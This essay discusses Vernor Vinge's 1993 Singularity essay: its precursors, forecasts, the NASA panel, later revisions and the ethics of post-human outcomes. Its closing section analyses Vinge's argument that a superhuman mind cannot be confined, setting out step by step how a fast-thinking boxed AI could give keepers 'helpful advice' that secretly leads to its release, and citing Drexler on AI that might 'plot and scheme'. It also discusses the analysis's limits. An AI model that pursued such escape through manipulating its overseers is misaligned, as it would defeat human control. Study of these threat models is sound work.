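# Vinge's 1993 Singularity Essay: Unknowable Outcomes, Doubts about Confinement, and Their Reception

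## Vinge's 1993 essay and the ideas it built on

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* is a short essay on what happens if people create minds more intelligent than their own. Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, presented it at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within about thirty years and would then drive technical progress itself. He called this change "the Singularity" and argued that people living before it could not know what the world would be like afterwards. He also thought that it might end in human extinction, and that nobody could keep such a mind safely confined while using its answers.

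Vinge taught in the Department of Mathematical Sciences at San Diego State University and also wrote fiction. According to the biographical note in a later reprint, *What Is the Singularity?*, five of his works won the Hugo Award, the best-known prize in science fiction, including the novels *A Fire Upon the Deep*, *A Deepness in the Sky* and *Rainbows End*.

### The symposium

VISION-21 was a two-day meeting, on 30 and 31 March 1993, about science and engineering "in the era of cyberspace". The Ohio Aerospace Institute and NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland sponsored it. The foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), gives the venue as the Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. NASA's catalogue record lists the research center as the venue, which looks like an error.

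The organisers wanted far-term ideas and chose four keynote speakers who had each done notable work in two fields. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had also proposed ways to use tethers for orbital transport. Carol Stoker of NASA's Ames Research Center worked on remotely operated robots and on Mars. Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality, worked on both its art and its science. Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote novels. Other papers covered rocket-engine simulation, the Fermi paradox and a plan to colonise the galaxy. The audience was receptive to wild ideas, but most of its members were not AI specialists.

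Marc Millis of NASA Lewis opened the proceedings by describing how technologies usually develop. Early effort yields little, a breakthrough brings rapid gains, and then physical limits slow progress until a different technology takes over, as jets replaced propeller aircraft. Vinge's subject, superhuman intelligence, was supposed to break this pattern, because each improvement in the intelligence doing the inventing would make the next one easier. He saw no reason why the process should stop at the human level.

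### Vinge's fiction, von Neumann and Good

Vinge came to the idea as a working novelist. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) follows a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence by linking its brain to a computer. The *SF Encyclopedia* entry *Singularity* treats the animal hero as one of several devices that authors use to avoid portraying a mind greater than the reader's. Vinge used another in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters skip forward in suspended time, past the period in which the rest of humanity seems to have gone through a Singularity and vanished. By 1993 he was saying that writers of technically careful science fiction had run into "an opaque wall across the future".

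Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His idea was that once a human-equivalent machine existed, things would soon be very different, and because the creative drive would no longer come from people, the result would be "in some sense unknowable". He put this into print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for *Omni* magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he later called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* reproduces both passages in its entry *Singularity*. In the column he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, and complained that a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed an intervening nuclear war to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

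The word "Singularity" and the central claim were about ten years old when NASA asked Vinge for a talk. By his own account, the talk added a search for precursors, and he found two important ones.

One was a remark in a memorial article on John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found modern computing. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled his friend's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science. He then summed up, in one sentence of a long obituary, a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as the two men knew them could not continue. Ulam did not say who had used which words. He did not mention intelligent machines in that passage, although he discussed von Neumann's work on computing and automata elsewhere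 in the article. Vinge wrote that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

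Good's condition relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, so the machine must already be somewhat docile before anyone asks. Vinge did not think it would be. He answered that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but said he had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences".

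The charge fits the passage Vinge quoted but is unfair to Good, who had already written in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge reread the 1965 paper ten years after the symposium and found it "even more insightful" than his quotation had shown. Good had suggested that a partnership of humans and machines might come before the ultraintelligent machine, and had proposed mixed human and computer chess teams. Vinge had also proposed such teams in 1993, as part of his alternative to AI.

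Good also thought that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge quoted this prediction too, with seven years of the century left.

### Four routes and a date

Vinge defined the Singularity as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. He did not count rapid change alone. Without superhuman minds, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Others soon used the word more loosely. The *Historical Dictionary* cites Marc Stiegler using it in 1989 for a time when the effort to keep up with technology will overwhelm us, and a *New Yorker* writer using it in 2011 for the moment when AI becomes as strong as human intelligence. Whether a forecast of the Singularity comes true can therefore depend on which definition is used.

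Vinge based his expectation of so sharp a break on an analogy. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, in which each variation has to be tested in the world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments much faster than humans do would differ from us roughly as much as we differ from the lower animals. Vinge presented this as the best analogy he could see, and he did not model how long one generation of minds would need to design the next.

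He saw four ways to get there:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about advanced AI.
- Large computer networks might "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
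- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge counted the variety of routes as a further reason for confidence that the event would occur. But the variety adds confidence only to the extent that the routes are independent, and a long stall in computer hardware would have held back all four. Vinge said that AI, networks and interfaces all depend in large part on better hardware, and in 2003 he added that biology depends on it indirectly.

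Vinge based his forecast on the same trend in hardware, and believed that humans would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years, so Vinge was more specific. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he did not give a probability.

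Vinge had limited evidence for these dates. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware as powerful as a human brain was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, and that computers might therefore fall short by as much as a factor of ten billion. Vinge allowed that if this last group was right, there might never be a Singularity. The sign would be hardware performance starting to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further gains required.

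Vinge's forecast is consistent with Moravec's estimate only if hardware matches the brain's power fairly early in Moravec's range. Vinge expected developing the software to involve many false starts, so he expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware reached parity late in Moravec's range, those machines would arrive after 2030, when Vinge's forecast window ends.

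As of October 2026, the earlier date is twenty-one years past and the later one is a little over four years away. AI systems now do a good deal of expert work in mathematics and programming, but people still direct the research that produces new systems, and no system yet meets Vinge's definition. The forecast is therefore still open, although the essay's "thirty years", counted from the symposium, ended in March 2023.

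### The order of the argument

After defining the Singularity, Vinge asked whether people could avoid it. He allowed that it might be impossible, but argued that if it could happen it would, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could keep a superhuman mind harmless through physical isolation or built-in rules and still use its results. Vinge disagreed. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind of the human kind that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind better than human in kind as well as speed. If the Singularity could be neither prevented nor confined, he thought the result could be "pretty bad", with extinction as one possibility. He also considered intelligence amplification (IA), which would reach superhuman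 ability by improving people, their tools and their networks instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought IA was probably easier than AI and had hoped to find it clearly safer, but could not say that it was. The essay ends with the best case, which he found nearly as strange as the worst.

The unpredictability claim underlies all this, but Vinge did not always state it equally strongly. In *Wired* in 1995, he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity, a passage kept in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the Internet. This is much stronger than "in some sense unknowable", his phrase in the *Locus* interview. It is also hard to reconcile with the essay, where he recommended thinking about strong superhumanity to get the best guesses about the world to come.

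### Three versions of the text

NASA printed the symposium text in the proceedings, Conference Publication 10129, and Vinge kept the same text on his university web page. A "slightly changed" version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. A copy at Carnegie Mellon under the shorter title *Technological Singularity* (1993) appears to use the magazine's wording.

Some of the cuts are harmless, but those in the passage on confinement change its meaning. At the symposium, Vinge reported Drexler as agreeing that superhuman intelligences were coming and that they "pose a threat to the human status quo"; in the magazine, Drexler agrees only that they are coming. In the symposium text, a fast-thinking prisoner gets free by giving its slower masters "helpful advice". In the magazine, the prisoner just comes up with "a way to escape", which omits the point that the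 advice the masters wanted is what lets it out. Vinge first doubted that rules strict enough to be "safe" would leave a machine competitive, but in the magazine "safe" became "effective". The magazine version also omits the abstract, and with it the flat prediction that the human era would end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence.

Vinge annotated the magazine text in 2003, and the result appeared as *Technological Singularity* (2013) in *The Transhumanist Reader*. He still called the 2005–2030 range "reasonable", but he now thought that in 1993 he had missed the strongest argument against a Singularity, which is that people might have all the hardware they need and never learn to organise it. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware it runs on. Under that law, a thousandfold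 gain in hardware, from a million units to a billion, raises the maximum effectiveness of software by only half, because the base-10 logarithm goes from six to nine.

He also distinguished a "hard takeoff", a transition to superhuman control that takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In 1993 he had written as if the human era might end within a month or two of the first awakening, or within a day or two. A soft takeoff seemed to him much easier to plan for.

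Max More, who edited *The Transhumanist Reader* with Natasha Vita-More, was a founder of the extropians, a movement that began in California in the late 1980s and wanted to use technology to overcome people's biological limits. Its members had a reputation for optimism about technology and debated largely on an email list. The novelist Charlie Stross (2002) told the list that *Whole Earth Review* planned to devote an entire 2003 issue to the Singularity and had invited Vinge and others to write for it. Vinge probably wrote his annotations for that issue.

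## What the essay said about the world after superhuman intelligence

Vinge made three claims about the world after the Singularity and did not always distinguish them. He thought that people living before the Singularity could not predict the details of that world, that they could not tell how good or bad it would be for them, and that some of the possible outcomes were very bad. A reader can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others.

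The text supports the claim about details most explicitly. Vinge called the Singularity a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His evidence was the "opaque wall" that he and other science-fiction writers had run into, which they had once been able to put millions of years ahead. By 1993, Vinge thought, even an interplanetary empire lay beyond it. He expected other artists to face the same problem, and had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects when ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

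Vinge's account of science fiction writers struggling to imagine the future is evidence about storytelling, though. A novelist needs characters, motives and daily life, and so may get stuck long before a forecaster who only wants to know whether people will still be alive.

The claim about value rests mostly on a comparison with the rise of humankind. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would follow the first awakening, and this was the one he gave. He did not develop it, but the arrival of humans went well for the ancestors of dogs and badly for the dodo, and neither could have predicted the outcome. Vinge added that despite his "rampant technological optimism", he would sometimes rather view these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

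Vinge's claim that the outcome might be terrible is more modest than it sounds, because he attached no probability to it. His prediction that the human era would end is also weaker than a prediction of extinction, since it means only that humans would no longer drive events. In that sense, the human era ends even in his best case.

### Where the "benevolent gods" come from

People can judge the value of a future without knowing its details, just as a patient who knows nothing about surgery can have good reason to expect a cure. Vinge described a future that is clearly good but obscure in its details when he discussed building rules into a superhuman mind, as Isaac Asimov did with his fictional robots. He asked readers to imagine a willing slave with a thousand times their capabilities, which could grant all their safe wishes ("whatever that means") in only a thousandth of its time. People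 would then live in a universe they never really understood, "but filled with benevolent gods".

Readers can easily mistake the phrase for Vinge's forecast. It appears once in the essay, right after he argues that safe rules would make a machine uncompetitive. He called the obedient machine a wonderful dream, joked that one of his wishes might be to become a god himself, and then discussed how bad things could get if the dream failed. The magazine version leaves the passage out.

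### Extinction and what might be worse

Vinge gave human extinction one sentence, without describing how it would happen. In brackets he added Drexler's remark about nanotechnology, the proposed construction of materials and machines atom by atom. Drexler had suggested that, given everything such technology could do, governments might simply decide that they no longer needed citizens. Vinge did not explain the remark, but governments depend on citizens for work, taxes and soldiers, and a technology that supplied all of these would end that dependence. The danger in this case comes from other people, and it would not require a hostile machine or, arguably, a superhuman one.

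Vinge then wrote that physical extinction "may not be the scariest possibility", and asked his readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. He thought some of the cruder physical abuses were implausible, presumably because a superhuman mind would have no use for meat or hides. But he expected the new world to have plenty of uses for automation of about human ability, which might run autonomous devices or serve as "self-aware daemons" (background programs) inside larger minds. He thought a strongly superhuman mind, one better than human in kind, would probably be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made up of many smaller agents. Vinge supposed that some of these agents would be very competent.

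Some of these human equivalents might only process signals, and would be "more like whales than humans". Others might be very like people, but so dedicated to one task that today they would be in a mental hospital. Perhaps none of them would be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to what we now call human.

Vinge did not explain why this might be worse than extinction, and he hedged the claim with "may not be." The most likely reason is that he described at least some of these minds as self-aware. A self-aware component might suffer, or be unable to want anything except its work, for as long as the larger mind ran it, whereas extinct humans could not suffer.

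Vinge's argument has a gap here because it assumes that human-equivalent ability would bring self-awareness, or at least that larger minds would have some reason to use self-aware parts. Signal processing does not obviously need awareness, and engineers usually prefer components that have only what the job requires. If ability is possible without awareness, the niches could be filled by parts that are not self-aware and so give nobody a reason to pity them.

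The comparison with animals supports some of Vinge's fears better than others. It shows that a stronger mind can do enormous harm to weaker ones without hating them, as people do to birds when they clear a forest. It is much less useful for predicting the kind of harm, because people use animals for food, labour and company, and a superhuman mind need not want any of these from us. Animals also had no part in making humans, a difference Vinge recognised. "We are the initiators", he wrote, with the freedom to set initial conditions and make some outcomes less hostile than others. He compared this to starting an avalanche, since small things can trigger even the largest one, and admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

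### The best case

Vinge next supposed that people could tailor the Singularity to their most extravagant hopes. Humans would then become their own successors, and knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. People who chose to remain unaltered could hope for benign treatment. The successors might even give them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Progress would continue in this golden age, although the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969 that a golden age would end progress. People could live for as long as they could make the universe last.

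Vinge saw philosophical problems even here, starting with immortality. He argued that a mind of fixed capacity cannot live forever, because within a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person, so only a mind that keeps growing could. He asked what fellow-feeling such a mind, once it had grown great enough and looked back, could have with the soul it originally was. The later mind would be everything the original had been, but also vastly more.

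The figure of a few thousand years can only be a guess about psychology. In a workshop paper printed in NASA's proceedings, Moravec estimated that fewer than a thousand trillion bits would hold the equivalent of a human brain. The number of possible states of a store that size has about 300 trillion digits. A mind passing through a trillion states a second for five thousand years would go through a number of states with only 24 digits, so it would not run out of new ones. Vinge presumably meant that it would keep returning to the same thoughts and habits. By 1998 he was more relaxed about the limit. Replying to comments on the essay collected by Robin Hanson, a member of the extropian list, Vinge said he could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand. To live a million or a billion, he would have to become something much greater, and he did not object to that.

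In the best case, Vinge wanted humans to become their own successors, so that memory of their origins would restrain them. The question about fellow-feeling weakens this case more than he acknowledged. If a mind that has grown enough may feel little for its own earlier self, it may feel even less for a stranger who stayed behind. Unaltered people would then be least protected in the long run, when the successors are most powerful.

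The other difficulty concerns the self. Vinge observed that hard-headed rationalism had rested on the idea of ego and self-awareness for centuries, and that AI researchers were now attacking that idea. He thought that networks would also undermine it, in a different way. People's minds stay separate because they exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing. Strongly superhuman minds would be able to communicate at many different rates, some far higher. They could copy and merge pieces of ego, and a self-aware mind could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. Vinge wrote that one begins to feel, when thinking about this, how strange the new era would be, however cleverly and benignly people brought it about.

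Vinge concluded that from one angle the vision looks like a place "where we can truly know one another and understand the deepest mysteries", but from another it is a lot like his worst case. He did not explain the resemblance, but in both pictures human-sized minds become parts of something larger. The difference seems to be whether the parts joined willingly and whether they gain anything from the whole. After merging, a mind may no longer be able to answer either question as the person it was before.

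### Good, evil and the Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge did not choose between the two angles because he thought the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". That frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only limited communication between them. Blame and fairness depend on being able to tell people apart. If one mind wrongs another and the two then merge, it is hard to say who owes what to whom.

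This is a stronger claim than saying that people cannot tell how good the future will be. Someone who does not know whether a distant country is rich or poor still knows what "rich" means. Vinge was suggesting that the words people would use to judge the future might stop applying. However, his argument is narrower than his conclusion. It applies to minds that merge and divide, but not to people who die before any merging starts, unaltered people who depend on their successors' goodwill, or a self-aware component that suffers as a distinct individual. Ordinary moral language describes these three cases well enough, and Vinge used it himself when he hoped for "benign treatment".

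He also expected some notions of ethics to survive, and thought that much of what people value, such as knowledge and memory, "need never be lost". He saw a hint of the new ethics in what he called I. J. Good's Meta-Golden Rule, which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had stated it. In his bibliography, he asked for help finding the source and listed some related work on "metalaw", a proposed set of principles for dealing with extraterrestrials.

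Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and said that most of his friends did not believe in it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". Under the ordinary golden rule, the people you treat well can often return the favour. A chimpanzee cannot reward people for kindness in any way that would matter to them, and a superhuman mind has no evident reason to reward them on the chimpanzee's behalf. Vinge suggested that if humans were able to follow the rule, this might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in our universe. Humans would then be one known case of the strong treating the weak well without needing to.

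One case is weak evidence, and the same reasoning works against us if humans fail the test. Vinge also thought the advice might have come too late. He offered the rule as a hope and did not predict that superhuman minds would obey it. The magazine version includes the bad cases but omits the rule.

### The panel discussion

The four keynote speakers discussed the same subject on a panel, which NASA printed at the end of the proceedings. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked what purpose in life computers would have once they were smarter than people and factories could make them. Moravec answered, "Competing against each other." Vinge pointed out that Moravec had not said "competing against us". Moravec replied, "No, we are out of the game."

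Moravec was then writing a book whose subjects, according to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, included "the eventual retirement of humanity". In the short version he gave the panel, companies automate every job, from the president's to those on the factory floor, but keep paying taxes, which support everyone. At first the companies compete for people's money, because they need it to buy land and raw materials. Later they compete for territory in space, and dealings with humans become a tiny part of what they do. Moravec meant this to be reassuring, but it can also be read as worrying. Supporting humanity would cost the companies very little, but humans would have very little to offer or withhold if the companies stopped paying.

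Krueger, the virtual-reality pioneer, asked why the machines would have to compete. He said they would have no drive to reproduce, and he suspected that they would cooperate and stagnate unless somebody programmed competition into them. Moravec answered that selection would act on companies regardless of their machines' drives, because the companies that expanded most would end up dominant. In the transcript, Vinge then says that the first successful robots would probably be ones whose creators had a motive for making them competitive. This answers Krueger's objection, since the makers would supply the drive that the machines lacked, and it fits the essay's view that human rivalry makes the Singularity impossible to stop.

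The attribution is not quite certain, because the transcript lists two entries in a row for Vinge, and someone else may have made one of the remarks. The entry about bacteria matches what he wrote three years later, so if either remark is misattributed, it is probably the one about competitive robots.

Landis also asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge suggested weakening the word "design". He said nobody could design such a thing if that meant understanding it as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But builders of the largest systems were already starting to let their existing tools generate partial solutions, cull these with other tools and their own gut feeling, and do more of whatever worked. He said "the critters that made it" would not understand the final creature, even if it had merely human intelligence, and compared this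 with having children. Moravec agreed and said that in robotics, programs that learned thousands of settings for themselves were beating the hand-written programs of the 1970s.

Engineers now produce most advanced AI systems in roughly this way, so Vinge's answer has held up well. It also gave him a second reason to think the outcome unpredictable, one that does not depend on superhuman intelligence. In the essay he had joked that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers, who would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

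A member of the audience doubted that people could recognise a higher intelligence at all, any more than a rose bush can understand the deer that is eating it. Moravec replied that such an intelligence would "beat the pants off of us", in business for instance, and that any practical test, even chess, would settle the matter. On his view, a person may have no idea how an opponent thinks and still be able to tell who is winning.

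Near the end of the discussion, Landis asked how to get from where we are to where we want to be. After a digression into research funding, Stoker, the Mars researcher, returned to the question. If people were going to spend the next fifty years building machines that would put them out of business, she asked, "is that where we want to be?" Krueger expected people to invent new tasks for themselves, and said humans had already conceded many abilities to machines and animals without much distress. Moravec thought people might live rather like hunter-gatherers, with robots as the fruits of the land. Stoker asked what would happen when the machines were more intelligent at everything, and he said they would become part of the landscape.

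These answers address whether people could cope, not Stoker's question of whether they wanted to go. Krueger came closest to the essay's position when he mentioned a competition to reach "this place you don't want to go" and began a sentence about not getting there first, which he left unfinished. The transcript records no reply from Vinge. When asked at the end what technology he would wish for, Vinge chose cheap transport to low Earth orbit.

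### Vinge's later answer to the animal comparison

Vinge had told the panel that there are many styles of Darwinism, and that bacteria, which can swap genetic material, compete quite differently from animals. He developed this idea in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (Vinge, 1996), a talk for the 1996 British National Science Fiction Convention. He wrote that people fear the post-human era because they reason by analogy with how humans treat animals, and "from that they have much to fear". He now thought that other models of competition would fit better.

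Bacteria exchange genes across a very wide range of types, and losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. Vinge compared them to a library of some four billion years of answers, in which little is lost. Business corporations compete mainly through knowledge, and few of their members die when a corporation fails. Corporations also merge, grow and split up. He imagined a future network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Large minds would form to work on a hard problem and then break down into smaller ones, perhaps of human size. Competition would be more like sharing. Such a world would still be frightening, because it undermines the idea of a persistent self, but it "need not be a cruel world", nor one of "cold extinction".

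This does soften the 1993 text, but more for minds inside the network than for people who stay outside it. Bacteria can share because they can exchange genes, and an unaltered human would have no comparable link to the network. Vinge's own examples are also mixed. When oxygen poisoned the atmosphere almost two billion years ago, it drove the strictly anaerobic bacteria from the open surface. They survived in niches but lost nearly everything they had. Two years later, in his reply to the novelist David Brin, Vinge still said that his version of the Singularity did not preclude "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity".

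### Whether the essay is consistent

One objection is that Vinge made predictions about a world he called unknowable, even though his approach was meant to avoid naive prediction. He wrote that the world after the Singularity "will involve extremely high-bandwidth networking". He called variable bandwidth "a central feature" of strongly superhuman minds, and listed the copying and merging of selves among their "essential features".

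On one reading, the essay is coherent because people cannot know what the new world's inhabitants will think, want and do from day to day, but can infer a few general features of that world from what minds and networks will probably be able to do. These features include changes to the self that ordinary moral ideas do not cover, which supports the essay's claim about value. On this reading, the models that Vinge said must be discarded are the detailed ones that a novelist or planner uses.

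Much of what Vinge wrote later fits this reading. In 1996 he said that the post-human era was "in a sense" beyond human knowing, but that people could still see hints of it. In his 1998 replies he weakened his claim, saying that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also described his conjectures as scenarios that were not consistent with one another and did not need to be. That September, he told the extropian list that the form of the post-human environment was "not at all specified or restricted", and that he liked speculating about it. Hanson concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

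On the other reading, Vinge meant the word as he wrote it, and the essay contradicts itself. If all existing models fail at the Singularity, then so do models of networks, economic niches and competition, and he could not rely on them. This weakens his conclusion about good and evil most, because his argument that the old frame would not fit depends on knowing that minds would merge. Calling these passages scenarios does not remove the contradiction, since one sentence says what the world "will" involve. In 1998 Vinge wrote that his intuition still supported "the strong version" of the claim. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument for it and that several of his points depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially analogies with distributed computer systems.

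The coherent reading accounts for more of the text, but it makes the claim about details much weaker. It allows people to predict the broad features of the future, which an opaque wall would hide. The claim about value is then open to argument too, because people may be able to predict whether humans will still exist.

Vinge later allowed that whether the future is unknowable may depend on the observer. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban (2024) published a 2008 interview in which Vinge still believed in the "event horizon" more firmly than most people. He said that a goldfish could not understand his conversation with the interviewer, but that the point might be moot if humans became smarter along the way. Moravec had told him much the same in 1982, when he objected to the word "singularity" because someone taking part would find the change smooth. "I intend to ride that curve", Moravec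 had said. This would help people who change along with the machines, but not those who remain as they are or anyone who has to decide beforehand whether to start.

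## Why Vinge doubted that a superhuman mind could be confined

For people deciding whether to build a superhuman mind, a seemingly cautious option is to build it but confine it where it can do no harm, and take only its answers. Vinge credited this idea to Drexler and rejected it in a few paragraphs, calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". Any assessment of his argument must also consider what Drexler had proposed, which was more varied than Vinge's one-sentence summary.

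### What Drexler proposed in 1986

Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* is mainly about nanotechnology. Its central machine is the assembler, a device small enough to put single atoms where a program directs. A replicator is a machine that can also copy itself, and Drexler's great fear was that a dangerous one would get loose and spread like a germ. The book discusses AI because he expected automated systems to do engineering about a million times faster than people.

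In chapter 11, Drexler suggested keeping replicators behind several barriers or in laboratories in space. He thought this would be fairly easy because simple replicators "will have no intelligence" and nobody would design them to escape. He described a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a human hair, which the user controls from a computer. Layers of sensors surround the work space, and any attempt to break in or out sets off a charge that destroys the contents. Only information can leave the laboratory. After a public review of a design's safety, people could build it outside the laboratory with limited assemblers, which make only what their programs allow.

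Drexler relied on other safeguards for AI. An intelligent system would have many parts, some making shaky guesses and others discarding the bad ones, and a part that rejected actions on ethical grounds would amount to a conscience. Designers could include spare parts built on different principles, so that one fault would not disable them all. Drexler thought such machines might follow standards of truth and ethics more reliably than people do, since minds a million times faster than ours would "have more time for second thoughts". He concluded that people could make AI systems trustworthy, "at least by human standards". He added in a note that they need not all be trustworthy, so long as some were and helped to plan precautions against the rest. People would use intelligent machines to check one another, as the branches of a government do.

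He also doubted that a useful machine had to resemble a person. He and the software engineer Mark Miller were developing the idea of an "Agora", a market in which many independent programs would sell one another services. One program might suggest a change to a design and another might analyse it. Most of the programs would be simple and specialised, and good designs might emerge from their trading, much as organisms emerge from an ecology, with no single mind in charge.

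Vinge reduced Drexler's safeguards to "rules or physical confinement", a recognisable summary that made Drexler's position easier to attack than it was. "Rules" fairly describes the conscience and the ethical standards. "Physical confinement" fits the sealed laboratory, which lets people examine results before using them, but that laboratory holds assemblers and experiments. Drexler had called this safeguard easy because the things inside were mindless, and Vinge applied it to minds. Vinge also left out the most important safeguard in Drexler's account of AI, which is having the systems check one another.

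Drexler had described a similar danger seven years before Vinge's essay. In a note to chapter 5, he discussed "social AI", systems adapted to dealing with people. A machine able to pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, would have to plan and set goals as a human does. It could therefore "plot and scheme", and might persuade people to give it more information and ability. Drexler hoped that engineering systems could do without such skills, but he conceded that attempts to make them as useful as possible would inevitably include teaching them to understand human speech and desires.

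### The prisoner in the house

Vinge asked his readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with limited data access to the outside and to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that over a period of years, by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring about release. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

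1. The mind thinks far faster than the people who hold it.
2. Those people want its answers, so they leave a channel open and act on at least some of what it tells them.
3. The mind wants to get out.
4. With years to think, it can find advice that serves its keepers' purposes and also leads to its release.
5. The keepers cannot reliably distinguish such advice from advice that is merely useful.
6. So keepers who go on using the mind's advice will probably end up freeing it.

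Vinge stated that the prisoner thinks faster than its captors and could find advice for them that would also set it free. He left readers to work out most of the rest by imagining themselves confined to the house.

The ratio of a million to one gives these equivalents:

| Time for the keepers | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 10 seconds | nearly 4 months |
| 2.6 minutes | 5 years |
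| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,000 years |

A confined mind that thought a million times faster than the people guarding it would have about five years to plan in less than three minutes of their time. If they slept for eight hours, it would have about nine centuries.

But the same million-to-one difference in speed also works against the prisoner. If a keeper takes ten seconds to read and answer a message, the prisoner experiences a wait of nearly four months, and if a committee takes a week to decide, the wait is nineteen thousand years. Vinge mentioned elsewhere in the essay that a link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second. To the prisoner, such a link would seem to carry one bit a second, and a page of 2,000 characters would take more than four hours to arrive. The prisoner's five years of planning would last 2.6 minutes for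 the keepers, who could send about fifteen ten-second replies in that time.

The prisoner could not work out most of what those replies would contain just by thinking. It could deduce many consequences of what it already knew, but not what the keepers had decided that morning. It might rank a thousand guesses about the outside world, but it would still have to wait for evidence about which was right. This objection also counts against Drexler, who estimated that using million-fold faster engineering systems for a year would yield a million years' worth of engineering advance. Tiny machines might speed up some experiments, but many others would take as long as ever, and nothing in the box could make the people outside work faster.

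The prisoner's speed gives it more time to prepare. Its advice would still take effect at a human pace, perhaps over months, so the keepers would have time to change their minds. But any message they read might be the product of more thought than a human institution has ever given to anything, and they would have to judge it with an ordinary amount of attention. Vinge's wording is compatible with this, since he said that the prisoner would need years to come up with the advice but did not say how long the advice would take to work.

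He also thought that such a mind would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". He gave no reason, but at this speed a mind of fixed capacity would live through the few thousand years he allowed it in a day or two of outside time. Its keepers might therefore outlast a troublesome mind by ignoring it, but they would then get no answers until they started a new one.

### Usefulness and isolation

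The argument would hold at a speed ratio below a million, because it depends on the keepers using the machine's advice. Keepers who never read the machine's output are safe from its advice but get no use from it. If they carry out all its recommendations, it acts through them and is not meaningfully confined. Any practical arrangement is somewhere in between, and the more the keepers use the machine, the more it influences what they do. Stronger physical barriers would not change this, which is probably what Vinge meant by calling confinement "intrinsically" impractical.

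Vinge was right to call confinement "impractical" rather than "impossible". Under his argument, someone could still hold a superhuman mind securely by accepting very little from it. He did not examine how little, which surely depends on the kind of question the mind is asked. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, anyone can confirm by multiplication that two numbers are factors of a third, without trusting whoever supplied them. Nobody can check an economic policy this way, because its full effects appear only after people have adopted it. So the claim that keepers could not recognise dangerous advice is plausible for many of the most valuable answers and doubtful for some modest ones.

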